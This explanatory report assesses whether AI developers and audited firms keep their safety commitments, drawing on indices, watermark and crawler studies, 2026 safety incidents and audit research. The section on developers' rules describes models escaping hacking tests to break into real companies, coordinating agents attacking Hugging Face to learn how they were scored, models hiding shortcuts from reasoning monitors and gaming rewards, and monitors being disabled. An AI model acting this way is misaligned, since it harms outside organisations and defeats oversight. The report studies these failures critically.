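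Companies can also help write their own entries. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* lists seven companies that submitted reports for the 2025 edition, while the researchers prepared reports on the other six, including Anthropic. In the 2024 edition, developers released previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. The index is meant to encourage such disclosure, but a company's score can therefore rise by many points without any change in its practice. Because the index rewards openness, a developer could also frankly describe poor practice and still score well.

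The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, tries to grade safety itself. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine developers in July. They used public documents, benchmark results and the companies' survey answers, with a cut-off of 3 June. The grades run from A to F. "Existential safety" means how well a company is prepared to prevent AI from causing a catastrophe for humanity.

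| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | B- | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | none | F | D- | F |

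Four companies got a lower overall grade than in December, and only Meta got a higher one. Every company did better on sharing information than on existential safety, so an audit of openness alone would have made all nine look better. The experts also faulted the four highest-ranked companies for weakening earlier promises to pause development. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have replaced it.

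These grades depend on the experts' judgement, and each expert could decide how much weight to give each kind of evidence. The Future of Life Institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the experts disagreed. Wang and colleagues' scores are easier to check because they come with a reason and, where one exists, a source. But the rules that make the scores checkable also prevent scorers from marking a company down for what it does. Under those rules, Meta kept its point for protecting children. The institute's experts did consider what companies do. They found that the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI made reassuring statements that didn't match their companies' commercial behaviour, and concluded that stated commitments are an unreliable guide to safety practice.

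Even so, publishing a document can improve a grade. The institute advises companies on how to raise their future scores "with relatively modest effort". Its first recommendation to Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral is to publish a full safety framework, which a company could do in a month without running any additional tests.

### Watermarks that outsiders can look for

Some promises concern things companies release, such as images, so outsiders can test them without reading any documents. The White House signatories promised to develop *watermarks* (hidden patterns that identify an image or recording as AI-generated) or other ways of recording where content came from. They averaged 92 per cent on this commitment, their best result. Amazon, for example, got its point for images because it said that every picture from its Nova model carries a watermark.

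In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) studied 50 widely used image generators and built a tool to detect their marks. Only 38 per cent of the generators had adequate machine-readable marking, and 8 per cent put adequate visible labels on deepfakes.

The two results are compatible. Only eight of the White House signatories made image or audio models, so most of the 50 generators presumably came from companies that had made no pledge. The test also took place before August 2026, when marking became a legal duty in the EU. It does show that 92 per cent would be a misleading estimate of the share of AI images that carry a mark.

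Rijsbosch and colleagues also explain why some companies have more reason to mark images than others. Customers often want pictures that nobody can identify as artificial. But a company that trains its own models benefits from recognising AI-generated images, because training on them makes models worse. This fits the prediction that firms more reliably carry out controls that protect themselves than controls that protect other people.

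A direct test of a company's images can miss a watermark. Meta states that it puts an invisible watermark in its images, but when Rijsbosch and colleagues wrote, the company had not released the tool needed to detect it. Outsiders could check Meta's visible labels and the information stored with the file, but could not verify the watermark.

More companies now mark their images. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) describes how OpenAI combines signed records of a file's origin with SynthID, a watermark that Google also uses. It adds that companies using these tools still need to test whether the marks survive cropping and sending through messaging apps. About 190 signatories of an EU code of practice have promised to provide detection systems, according to *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026). But EU law doesn't require independent audits of the marks, so the evidence for many of them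 will still come from the company that made the promise.

### Crawlers that ignore the sign on the door

Website owners can also check how AI companies collect text from their sites. The companies use *crawlers*, programs that visit web pages automatically. A site can publish a file called robots.txt that lists which crawlers should stay away from which pages. The file is only a request and can't block crawlers, but the site's own records show which ones read it and which pages they visited next.

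*Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) tested whether AI crawlers obey robots.txt, the file that tells crawlers which pages they may visit, by recording visits to the researchers' own websites for six months. Nine AI crawlers visited, and seven obeyed the file, including crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta. Bytespider, which belongs to TikTok's owner ByteDance, read the file but ignored it. Another OpenAI crawler, ChatGPT-User, visited once without reading the file, although it complied when the researchers sent ChatGPT to a site themselves. The researchers also tested 23 third-party crawlers, of which one obeyed the file and 20 never read it.

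Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, ran a larger experiment on their university's websites. They changed the rules in the robots.txt file and tracked 130 bots that identified themselves, over 40 days. The bots were less likely to obey stricter rules, and crawlers for AI search services rarely checked the file. Most of the nine crawlers in the earlier study were collecting data rather than searching, which may explain their better compliance. The two studies suggest that a company whose crawlers behave differently can't give one accurate answer about whether it respects website owners' wishes.

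A crawler that hides its identity can't easily be traced to a company, so the true rate of compliance is probably lower than these tests suggest. The same approach wouldn't work for most of the White House pledges, because red-teaming and security controls happen inside the company, where outsiders have nothing like a website's visitor records to check.

### Silence and unsupported claims

A company can score zero in a disclosure audit despite good practice. This is most likely for security, because publishing details of how it protects its model weights would help thieves. Wang and colleagues accept both this and the possibility that companies kept other promises without publishing evidence, since only one of the eight commitments required public reports.

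They reply that the companies made their pledges in public and the White House presented the pledges as a way of earning public trust. A pledge that nobody can check gives the public no assurance. They also note that at least one company met each of the three security indicators, so the others could presumably disclose as much without helping a thief.

The reply is persuasive about what outsiders are entitled to believe, since a customer of a company that scored zero has no published reason to think its model weights are safe. But that doesn't make the score evidence that the weights are unprotected. A government deciding whether to regulate security would need to know whether the company lacks protections or just hasn't disclosed them.

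A company can also earn a point for a practice that doesn't exist. OpenAI and Microsoft earned points for security by stating that they had secure research environments and controlled who had access. The statements may be true, but the scorers could check only that the companies had made them. MORSECORP, the defence contractor with the inflated cybersecurity score, would also have scored well if its auditors had relied on its own account.

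Scoring rules can add to both errors. The eight signatories that made no image or audio models all got full marks for watermarking, largely because they had nothing to watermark. Those marks were worth four of the 30 points, or 13 percentage points. Some signatories built few or no models of their own, so they had few weights to protect, but the rubric gave a company zero for security if it published nothing about them.

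Missing evidence lowers a score based on public disclosures, and unsupported claims raise it. As an invented example, suppose that 60 of 100 companies carry out some practice.

| Type of practice | Of the 60 that do it, number with published evidence | Of the 40 that don't, number that get credit anyway | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies have reason to keep it secret | 12 | 2 | 14% |
| Companies gain by advertising it | 57 | 32 | 89% |
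| Neither applies strongly | 36 | 24 | 60% |

The practice is equally common in all three rows, but the score ranges from 14 to 89 per cent. The first two results are close to the signatories' real averages for security and watermarking. Companies probably don't carry out both equally often, but we can't rule it out from the scores alone. In the last row the two errors cancel out, so the audit reports exactly the right share. But it is still wrong about 48 of the 100 companies, which matters a great deal to an investor choosing between two of them.

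Auditors could reduce the confusion by giving "not applicable" and "no information" their own categories instead of scoring them as ones and zeros, much as the researchers who checked climate targets separately counted those that had disappeared. They could also mark which points rest on a company's word and which rest on something an outsider has tested. Very few points on the White House commitments would fall into the second group.

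## Have leading AI developers followed their own safety rules?

Outsiders seldom see how an AI developer runs its safety tests, but some information becomes public when an accident spreads to another company's systems, an employee speaks out, an outside evaluator gets access, or the developer admits a mistake. In 2026 this happened often enough to compare several companies' rules with their conduct. Most of the known failures involve controls that a company applied in some places but not others, or that broke without anyone noticing. Companies have also rewritten rules shortly before following them would have required a sacrifice.

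### Early promises

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to spend 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then on learning to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team, which was to finish the work in four years. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that it had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had a lot more to do. Jeremy Kahn then reported in Fortune, citing several people familiar with the team's work, that the team never received the promised share and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests.

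If these accounts are right, OpenAI never put the commitment into effect. It assigned the people but not the budget.

Late or missing safety reports are harder to judge. In July 2023, Google and OpenAI were among the companies that promised the White House they would publish a report on each significant new model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published its report about three weeks later. It told TechCrunch that the first release was experimental and that it had already tested the model. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a safety report and said that the model was not at the frontier. Whether either company broke the pledge depends on what counts as a significant release, which the pledge largely left the companies to decide.

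### Rules revised before they applied

All three leading developers have safety frameworks and have changed them since the start of 2025. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dates from September 2023 and originally committed the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle.

The clearest case of a company weakening a rule before it applied came in May 2025. Eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, its first model released under a stricter security standard, Anthropic narrowed that standard so that it no longer covered theft attempts by some employees. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, drew attention to the change. Anthropic had listed it in the policy's public record of revisions, but the company still complied with a lower standard than the one it had originally set.

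In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with a weaker one. Time reported that the company would now delay development only if it believed both that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, argued that stopping would not help anyone while competitors carried on. The old promise might have become hard to keep within months, since in April Anthropic judged its next model, Claude Mythos Preview, too good at hacking for general release. But the new policy added a requirement to publish regular risk reports, which have since revealed several of the company's failures.

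OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework lets the company relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, say publicly that it is making the adjustment, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, noticed that the new version also required fewer tests of models that OpenAI had trained further for particular uses. OpenAI had left this out of its list of changes, which comes close to withdrawing a commitment without announcing it.

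Google said in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. The September 2025 version was stricter in some respects, adding a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale.

Clauses like these weaken a company's commitments, which makes the company less likely to break them. They also make each company's safeguards depend partly on its least careful competitor.

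### Tests that reached real companies

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta promised the White House in 2023 that they would test new models for dangerous hacking abilities. In these tests, a developer switches off safeguards that it keeps on for customers, to see what the model can do without them, so the test is safe only if the model can't reach real systems.

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from such a test. Anthropic began checking its own records two days later. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). One model reached a database of real records, and another published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems. The prompts said the models had no internet access,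 but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that had built the tests. Neither company had checked. Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither of those had noticed the break-in.

The missing check was a mistake, but an uneven policy made it more dangerous. In April, Anthropic had begun a company-wide effort to improve security and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The company admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that this effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. It monitored some high-risk tests as they happened, but generally used software to review only a sample of the records afterwards.

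In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, because the models had seemed to believe that everything they attacked was part of the exercise. On 9 September, it withdrew that explanation and concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It added that it should not have made strong claims about what a model believed based only on what the model wrote. Its audits before release had given it no warning of misbehaviour this serious.

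Anthropic's count of incidents also changed. Its first search had missed a set of records, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Those records contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious. Anthropic might have found the missing records eventually, but it found them in August because it had agreed to an outside review.

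Meta and Google confirmed similar accidents in which their models entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

### OpenAI's missed warnings

OpenAI's incident was larger. Its agents were supposed to work alone on a hacking test. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of the agents communicated on an improvised message board. About 700 of these then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

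OpenAI already had a control that could have caught this but, as at Anthropic, had applied it in only some of the places that needed it. It used software to monitor the written reasoning of models in many of its training runs and in most of its staff's use of coding agents. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) states that these monitors did not run on the tests in question. The company estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

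People also noticed warning signs and did not stop the work:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a hacking test in which agents were using a message board, but the on-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required, according to OpenAI's technical report.
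- On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken over an internal software service. They made repairs, and the tests resumed on 7 July.
- On 8 July, agents set up a new message board. They compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.
- On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI to discover what had happened.

The June alert is the most revealing of these cases because the control worked and a person reviewed the result, but the review changed nothing. The on-call staff may have had good reasons, given what they knew then. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the response in July did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

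OpenAI accepts that the incident should never have occurred. It now requires monitoring of a model's reasoning in all training and testing where the model is at least this capable and can use tools. After an alert of the highest severity, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule removes some of the discretion on-call staff had in June, and an outsider with access to the logs could check whether staff follow it. California is suing over the incident.

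### Training on the reasoning by accident

Monitoring a model's written reasoning helps only if that reasoning reveals what the model is doing. Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues, including researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that some kinds of training could make that reasoning less revealing. A model penalised in training for writing that it will cheat may learn to cheat without saying so.

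Google's stated practice is not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. In October 2026, it disclosed in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that it had accidentally broken this rule in one training run, when a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's reasoning. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61 per cent less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Google presented the result as an example of why it has the rule.

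Anthropic had made a similar mistake. In August it disclosed that some of its training runs had accidentally used the model's reasoning, which it works hard to avoid. It traced the problem to several software faults, added technical safeguards, and required staff to recertify every repaired training environment before using it.

Both companies broke their own policies by mistake, and both have good reason to want the policies to work, since they rely on their models' reasoning to catch misbehaviour. These cases show that a rule adopted in good faith can fail inside complicated software while everyone believes it is in force. Google's monitoring would have seemed to show an improvement, because less cheating appeared in the reasoning.

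Anthropic's human checks also had a weakness. The company's software flagged faulty training environments, but Anthropic found that reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use longer.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's report of the same name, highlights a longer lapse. Anthropic disclosed that the software screening for chemical and biological dangers had a gap that the company didn't notice for eleven months. This too looks like an accidental failure.

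### A threshold at twice the speed

Anthropic's risk reports also estimate how much AI is speeding up the company's own research, because systems that improve AI very quickly could advance faster than people can oversee them. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the threshold in the version of the Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July. Anthropic crosses it when the company observes or expects its models to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause.

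The public version of Anthropic's August report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, which was less certain. The private version gave a central estimate slightly below two and described it as more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from another figure in the private version.

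The public sentence was not false, but someone who read only that sentence could have thought Anthropic was comfortably below the threshold, when its own staff were unsure whether it was. The rule also covers what the company *expects*, so an estimate just under two gave little reassurance in a year when progress was accelerating.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, and also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic had crossed it by November, but was writing in a personal capacity and had not seen the unredacted evidence.

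In early November, Anthropic told investors that it might soon meet the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. The company based this on its expectations for future models rather than its observations of current ones, so it did not concede that the August report was wrong.

If the company had crossed the threshold by July, it carried out its assessment, but the assessment didn't serve its purpose. The evidence doesn't show whether the company had crossed it. METR estimates that progress is about twice as fast as before, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR's estimate also concerns well-specified tasks, whereas the policy refers to overall progress. Because nobody can measure progress to within 50 per cent,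 the company has a lot of freedom to decide when the threshold applies.

In May, METR (2026) found a similar problem in an earlier Anthropic report, from February, which did not adequately support its conclusion about the same risk. METR also found that the company's survey of its own staff was weak evidence, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response.

### Reviewers who depend on an invitation

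METR's work is the closest thing to an independent check on most of these cases, but the companies decide what METR can see and publish.

| Review | Access | Company's rights | What the company removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Hugging Face incident (August) | Six days on site and over 1,000 full transcripts | Could redact non-public information | Nothing important beyond what the reviewers note |
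| Anthropic's report on misaligned models (October) | The internal version of the report | Could redact the review or veto its publication | Nothing |
| Speed of research at Anthropic (November) | Extensive internal data and staff interviews | Could redact non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe the October review as relatively lightweight and expect different terms in future. For the November review, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the redactions protect information that could speed up other developers. This is a reasonable concern in the field METR was assessing, but the public was least able to check the evidence in this review,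 which had the deepest access.

The scope of a review can matter more than redactions. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to look only at 7 to 13 July. This excluded the training incidents in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems and the company's investigation. Wijk and colleagues, who took no payment from OpenAI, also did not see or verify OpenAI's report before publication. The public therefore has an outside account of what the agents did, but most of what it knows about the managers' decisions comes from OpenAI.

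Anthropic agreed to broader terms for its four containment incidents. METR can read records from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it.

A dispute at OpenAI raises the question of what employees may tell an evaluator. OpenAI has a published 2024 policy that protects staff who raise concerns. In October 2026, it dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI says an investigation found that they had broken rules on handling sensitive information, and denies dismissing them for raising safety concerns. The researchers accuse the company of putting its interests before safety.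 Korbak said that talking to METR, an evaluator, was his job, and that he was told the problem was how he communicated with it.

If OpenAI is right, it enforced a confidentiality rule and there is no gap between its commitments and its practice, but if the researchers are right, its protection for staff who raise concerns failed them. Nobody outside the company has published the evidence needed to decide. The three researchers fear that OpenAI's communications about them have discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety, which may also affect what outsiders learn.

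### Safety measures that cost something

Developers have also slowed down or given up revenue for safety. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after it saw signs that the model was learning to game its rewards. In April, it froze changes to its main training environments for about a month and found faults in more than 10 per cent of them. Its product teams stopped developing most new features while staff worked on security. That month it also limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations for use in securing their software.

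OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models after the Hugging Face incident. In late August, its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold, and the company described significant costs and delays. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks.

Critics can't easily dismiss measures this expensive, or damaging disclosures, as ethics washing. The commentator Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was sceptical of Anthropic's risk reports but changed his mind because they reveal alarming facts that the company did not have to disclose. His praise assumes that Anthropic is not leaving out the most alarming ones.

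A costly pause is good evidence that someone in the company can stop profitable work, even if ethics staff usually can't. It is weaker evidence that the company keeps its promises, because Anthropic and OpenAI had not promised most of these measures in advance, and OpenAI paused only after an accident. The cost also doesn't show how much safer the pause made anyone. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. But Amodei said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment, and its value depends mainly on what staff do with the time.

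### The companies missing from the record

Most of the known failures happened at Anthropic and OpenAI, but this doesn't show that they are the least careful developers. Between July and September, the number of known containment incidents at Anthropic rose from zero to four, but all four had happened before the company began looking for them. Two of the victims hadn't noticed anything. If Anthropic hadn't looked, it would probably still have no known incidents.

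Outside evaluators add to the imbalance because they find problems at the companies that let them in. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have given METR access to internal models, according to METR (2026). At Anthropic, a METR researcher spent weeks testing the software that monitors the company's agents and managed to disable or fool it with modest effort, although monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately. A company that refuses such testing avoids embarrassing findings but keeps any weaknesses it has.

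Much less is known about internal testing at xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, all of which the AI Safety Index gave low grades for sharing information. Ranking developers by their number of known incidents would therefore reward those that do the least to find and publish incidents, and give the others a reason to stop doing so.

The published cases show how controls fail more clearly than how often they fail. Misconfigured tests, monitors that cover only some work and alerts that nobody acts on could occur at any developer. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings. Logs kept to a common standard would allow comparisons between companies, but only if the companies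 that disclose the least also kept them.

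## Do audits and certificates show that a policy works?

METR reviews AI developers only when they invite it, and most firms that use AI never get such a review. They can instead buy an audit or a certificate, which customers often treat as proof that a firm keeps its promises. *Assurance* means independently checking the evidence about a claim and stating a conclusion. Its value depends on which claim the auditor checks and on who chooses and pays the auditor.

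### What an auditor can conclude

An auditor can check whether a firm has designed a suitable control, whether the control operated over some period, or whether it achieved its aim. Suppose an auditor visits the hypothetical employer whose reviewer spends eight seconds on each application.

| Conclusion | Typical evidence | Likely result for the employer |
|---|---|---|
| The control is well designed | The hiring manual and the reviewer's job description | Pass, unless the auditor asks how long a review takes |
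| The control operated all year | A sample of applications, each with a logged review | Pass |
| The control achieved its aim | Planted errors, or a slow second review of a random sample | Fail, if the reviewer missed wrongful rejections |

Most certificates cover the design or operation of a company's controls. US software companies, for example, often give customers a SOC 2 report as evidence of their security. For a Type 1 report, an auditor assesses the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls operated as designed over several months. The auditor doesn't conclude in either report that the company can keep attackers out.

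Audits also differ in how much evidence the auditor gathers. For *reasonable assurance*, the auditor gathers enough to state that a claim is correct in all important respects. For *limited assurance*, the auditor gathers less and states only that nothing came to light to suggest the claim is wrong. An auditor who gathers less evidence is more likely to miss a problem, even though the two statements sound alike.

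Sampling can miss failures too. If the reviewer skipped 500 of the 10,000 applications, an auditor who checked 25 at random would have a 28 per cent chance of finding no skipped reviews. Checking 60 would reduce that chance to about 5 per cent.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors' independence comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how auditors were chosen, paid and checked (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

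Gujarat's High Court introduced compulsory audits in 1996 for plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant chose and paid an auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure its pollution. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the readings.

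The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed about half of them under a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool, rather than the plant, paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.
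- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants audited under the old system. Their auditors had reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but 59 per cent of the repeat readings exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the repeat readings. The auditors seem to have made up readings that met the limit but were not suspiciously low.

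Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut such reports by about 80 per cent. The false-yes rate, the share of real violations that auditors reported as compliant, is easier to compare with the survey errors discussed earlier. The published figures imply that this rate fell from roughly 65 to 14 per cent.

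Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on recruiting more honest auditors.

### Cleaner plants, but not many more within the limit

About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at plants under both systems. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The size of the reduction also depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. Capping the most extreme 1 per cent of readings roughly halves the estimate, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

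The dirtiest plants made most of the pollution cuts. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. This fits the regulator's practice of reserving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. A plant could avoid those penalties by polluting less, even if it still exceeded the limit.

Because the researchers introduced the changes together, they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped, but that comparison was not part of the random assignment. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor who receives a higher fee but faces no checks can still invent the readings. If plants can still choose their auditors, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency even when their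 work is checked.

Gujarat's auditors were supposed to measure pollution, not just inspect paperwork. Asking auditors to measure outcomes therefore isn't enough if they lose business by reporting bad results.

### Certificates for environmental management

Certification to ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, doesn't depend on a facility's environmental outcomes. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) launched the standard in 1996. To be certified, a facility must review its environmental practices, make a plan, assign responsibilities and correct problems, but the standard sets no limit on its emissions. As in Gujarat's old system, the facility normally chooses and pays the auditor.

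Even so, certified facilities have done better in some studies. In *Covenants with weak swords*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied more than 3,000 US facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act and found that certified ones reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. The difference remained after they accounted for the facilities' past records and for facilities choosing whether to seek certification. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, a companion study of about 3,700 facilities, found that certification also improved compliance with government regulations.

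Potoski and Prakash suggest that outside audits discourage deliberate violations, while the management system helps facilities find violations they didn't know about. This could explain why ISO 14001 did better in these studies than Responsible Care, whose members assessed themselves when King and Lenox studied it. Setting up the ISO 14001 system and having it audited also cost between $25,000 and more than $100,000 per facility, which probably put off some firms that only wanted the certificate.

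Other researchers reached less favourable conclusions. Yin and Schmeidler (2008), in *Why Do Standardized ISO 14001 Environmental Management Systems Lead to Heterogeneous Environmental Outcomes?*, cite two studies that found no such benefit and four in which certification added little for facilities that already had a management system. They surveyed US certificate holders and found that facilities differed widely in how far they had built the standard into their daily operations. Facilities that had built it in more fully were more likely to report environmental improvements. But the facilities themselves reported both their use of the standard and their improvements, and managers who believe in a system may be more inclined to credit it with success.

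Aravind and Christmann (2011) found that certified facilities that implemented the standard well had better environmental performance than uncertified ones, but those that implemented it poorly did not. Ferron Vilchez (2016) explains that the poor implementers were those that had invested little time or money in maintaining and updating their systems.

These findings can all be true, because a certificate can be useful evidence about a large group of firms but poor evidence about any one of them. Suppose that 100 certified plants start with the same emissions, and that 40 of them cut their emissions by a quarter while the other 60 change nothing. The average cut is 10 per cent, and a researcher would correctly conclude that certified plants had improved. But a customer who picked one of them at random would probably get a plant that had changed nothing.

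### A certificate for managing AI

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission applied the same approach to AI in the standard ISO/IEC 42001, published as ISO's *Information technology* (2023). To conform, a firm must have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, and assess the risks of its AI systems and their possible effects on people. It must also choose controls, audit itself and correct its failures. These requirements are demanding, especially for a company that doesn't yet have a list of the AI systems it uses.

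However, the firm makes many of the decisions that determine how demanding the certificate is. It decides which activities the management system covers. A bank could include its customer service chatbot but leave out the model it uses for loan decisions, so anyone relying on the certificate needs to read its scope. The firm also sets its own criteria for which risks are acceptable. It compares its controls with a list in the standard, but can exclude any listed control it considers unnecessary if it documents its reasons.

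The standard sets no maximum error rate or level of bias. A firm must plan how to evaluate whether its actions against risk work, so a certified employer should consider whether human review catches mistakes. But the employer chooses how to measure this, and a certification auditor examines the management system rather than retesting the hiring software. ISO notes that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect".

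ISO writes the standard but doesn't issue the certificates. Firms buy them from certification bodies such as DNV. In *ISO/IEC 42001*, DNV advertises a "significant competitive advantage" for firms whose customers require certification. It also offers training and an analysis of where a firm's current arrangements fall short of the standard.

In July 2025, ISO published rules for these certifiers, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems*. A certifier must not advise its certification clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It may teach public courses and check whether a client is ready for an audit, but it must not recommend specific solutions. It also must not carry out a client's internal audits, even under another name.

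These rules prevent auditors from checking their own advice. They do less about auditors who want repeat business, which was the problem in Gujarat. A certifier that fails many clients may lose business to one that fails few, even if neither has given advice.

ISO/IEC 42001, the AI standard, dates only from December 2023, so it is still too new for the kind of evidence that exists on ISO 14001, the environmental standard. The earliest studies of environmental effects that Yin and Schmeidler cite appeared in 2001, five years after ISO 14001 was launched. A useful study of ISO/IEC 42001 would compare certified employers with similar uncertified ones, before and after certification, because counting certificates would show only how quickly firms are buying them.

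### The accusations against Delve

An audit report is worth even less if the auditor never examined the evidence. Delve is a start-up whose software helps companies obtain security reports such as SOC 2. In March 2026, an anonymous writer, DeepDelver (2026), alleged in *Delve* that the company produced fake evidence and wrote conclusions for audit firms that approved reports without real scrutiny. The American Bazaar quotes a further claim that Delve gave customers invented records of board meetings and tests.

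IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) describes allegations that audit conclusions existed before the audit period had ended, and that reports marked controls as effective when evidence was missing, such as evidence that the company had tested its response to a security incident. If the allegations are accurate, hundreds of companies may be relying on reports that don't reflect their real controls.

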